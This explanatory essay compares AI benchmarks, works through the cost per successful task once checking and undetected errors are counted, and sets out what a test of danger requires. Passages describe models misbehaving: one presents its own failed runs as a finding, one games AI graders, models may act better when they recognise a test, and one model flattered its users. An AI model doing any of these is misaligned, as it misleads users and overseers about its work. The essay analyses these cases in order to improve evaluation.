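In February 2026 the top score was 74% on GDPval but only 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although both test whether AI can equal a professional. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, which reported a similar gap earlier, attributes it to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval tasks mostly require documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which are longer and mostly require pictures, sound or 3D models. A forecast of what will happen to office jobs based on only one of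 these scores could be badly wrong in either direction.

The freelance score has since risen quickly. When the test launched, the best system completed six of the 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026) both give Fable 5's result as 16.1%. A chart in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows 15.8%, which would be 38 projects.

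OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The omission is odd at the start of an "AGI era", because GDPval is much closer to OpenAI's own definition of AGI than a set of games is. But even a perfect score wouldn't have met that definition. Brand and Burnham note that each GDPval task comes with clear instructions and all the necessary files, while employees often have to work out what is wanted and find the information themselves.

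Epoch AI tried to capture more of this messiness by testing models on its own work. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded each result against a checklist of what they would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

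Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the job. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who trusted the report might have published a false result, even though much of the work was good.

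In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities. None met the standard for employees. Similarly, Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted it to do.

Epoch's study covers a few tasks at one small organisation, and the way Epoch chose them makes the models look worse. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the October study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the models will always fail the tasks that remain. The number of tasks removed would then be a better sign of progress than the score.

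All of these tests cover separate tasks, but Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed an "Economic Turing Test" for whole jobs. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes if it does a job without revealing that it is an AI and the employer decides to hire it. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money involved. This test would be much closer to the Charter's definition, but running it would mean deceiving an employer for months.

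### When the better model is the worse buy

A buyer also has to consider the price. Suppose model A completes a task correctly 90% of the time at $20 an attempt, while model B succeeds 80% of the time at $8. A is more capable. If the buyer can see at once whether an attempt has worked, and each new attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost of a success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate:

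Model A: $20 ÷ 0.9 = $22.22

Model B: $8 ÷ 0.8 = $10

B costs less than half as much as A, although it fails twice as often. The buyer might do better still by using both. Suppose A can do everything B can, plus half the tasks B fails. Trying B first and sending only its failures to A costs $8 + 0.2 × $20 = $12 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, so each success costs $13.33. Using both this way is as reliable as using A alone and costs 40% less.

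Usually, though, somebody has to check the work. If a check costs $10, the cost of a success rises to $33.33 with A and $22.50 with B. B needs more attempts and therefore more checks, so A becomes cheaper once a check costs more than $88. Having a lawyer check a long contract could easily cost more than that.

Checkers also miss mistakes. Suppose a check costs $10 and the checker overlooks one failure in ten. A then produces an undetected error in 1% of attempts and B in 2%. The average cost of a success now depends on the damage from each undetected error, including the cost of redoing the task:

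| Costs included | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts only | $22.22 | $10.00 |
| Attempts and checks | $33.33 | $22.50 |
| Attempts, checks and undetected errors at $500 each | $38.89 | $35.00 |
| Attempts, checks and undetected errors at $2,000 each | $55.56 | $72.50 |

A is the better buy when an undetected error costs more than $780. A business might sensibly choose B to write product descriptions and A to prepare its tax returns. No benchmark can determine the better choice for every buyer, because that depends on how much checks and mistakes cost each one.

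Real price differences can be much larger. O’Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used index of AI ability but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. O’Shei suggests using such a model only for work that can run overnight and only when cheaper models fail. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. At a twentieth of the price, a model could succeed only a twentieth as often and still cost the same per success, if checking were free. Few buyers would want to sort through 19 failures for each usable result, so a price claim is of little use to them without a success rate.

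### How a good score can mislead

Companies can train a model towards a particular test, even if its questions are secret. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how this could work for its earlier puzzles. A developer could ask a model to invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train the next model on the reasoning behind them. The new model would then have much less to work out when it is given the real puzzles. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' code for turning numbers into colours, although the code wasn't in its instructions.

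This kind of training distorts a test of general ability more than a test of usefulness. A model that has practised on thousands of similar games may score well on ARC-AGI-3 without being any quicker to learn something new, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Practice on thousands of spreadsheets, however, may make a model more useful to accountants, and it is a problem for buyers only when the test tasks are unlike their own. Researchers can't tell from a rising score why a model improved, and treating the score as proof of general intelligence would be the "bad science" that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe.

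Test answers sometimes leak. According to Science News, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the test data while developing its o3 model. Models taking GDPval can search the web, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of its tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

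A company can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each rating up or down by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that enters only one equally good model will then seem to be behind.

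ARC Prize reduces this problem for GPT-6 Astra by publishing the scores for all six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapted setup, the scores range from 96.7% to 99.9%, so reporting only the best score would have made little difference.

Another weakness of Chatbot Arena is that voters may prefer a friendly, long or well-laid-out answer to a correct one. Users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o liked it, before OpenAI had to withdraw it. Tests with expert graders are less exposed to this problem but don't avoid it entirely. Brand and Burnham say that little is known about how GDPval and the Remote Labor Index stop graders from judging work by its appearance. AI graders may not help either, since Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing whatever such a grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else.

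Buyers can't always tell which benchmarks have these faults. Epoch AI published reviews of eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, found three flawed and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

### What a test of danger needs

A high score on any of these tests doesn't show that a model is safe. According to Justified Posteriors, 2.7% of the GDPval tasks that the AI lost involved a catastrophic error, such as recommending fraud or suggesting physical harm. If a model loses half of its comparisons, that is about one task in 74 overall. GDPval's main score counts such an error the same as a loss over slightly untidy formatting. A safety test has to record how serious each failure is and who would be harmed, including people who never used the model.

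Safety tests need testers who try to defeat the model's safeguards. The client in a Remote Labor Index project has a legitimate request, such as a set of animations, but some real users want help with a cyberattack and will rephrase a request many times to get it. Testers also have to give the model the same tools and access it will have in use, because a model that can only write text may be harmless until somebody connects it to a company's network.

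Serious failures may be rare, so testers need many trials to find them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never attacked systems that were off limits, but that doesn't rule out the risk. If a model behaves well in 300 independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. At that rate, a company that ran the model on a million similar tasks would see about 10,000 failures.

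A company that wants to show its model is useful has good reason to improve a poor setup, because it lowers the score. The company has less reason to do so when it wants to show that the model can't help with an attack, because a poor setup makes the model look safer. The model may also recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use. An outsider should therefore choose the setup for a test of danger, and should have enough time and access to draw out the most harmful behaviour the model is capable of.

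Someone has to decide before the test which result would stop the release. Unlike a buyer, who can choose another model if they dislike a GDPval score, the people an attack might harm can't choose which model the attacker uses.
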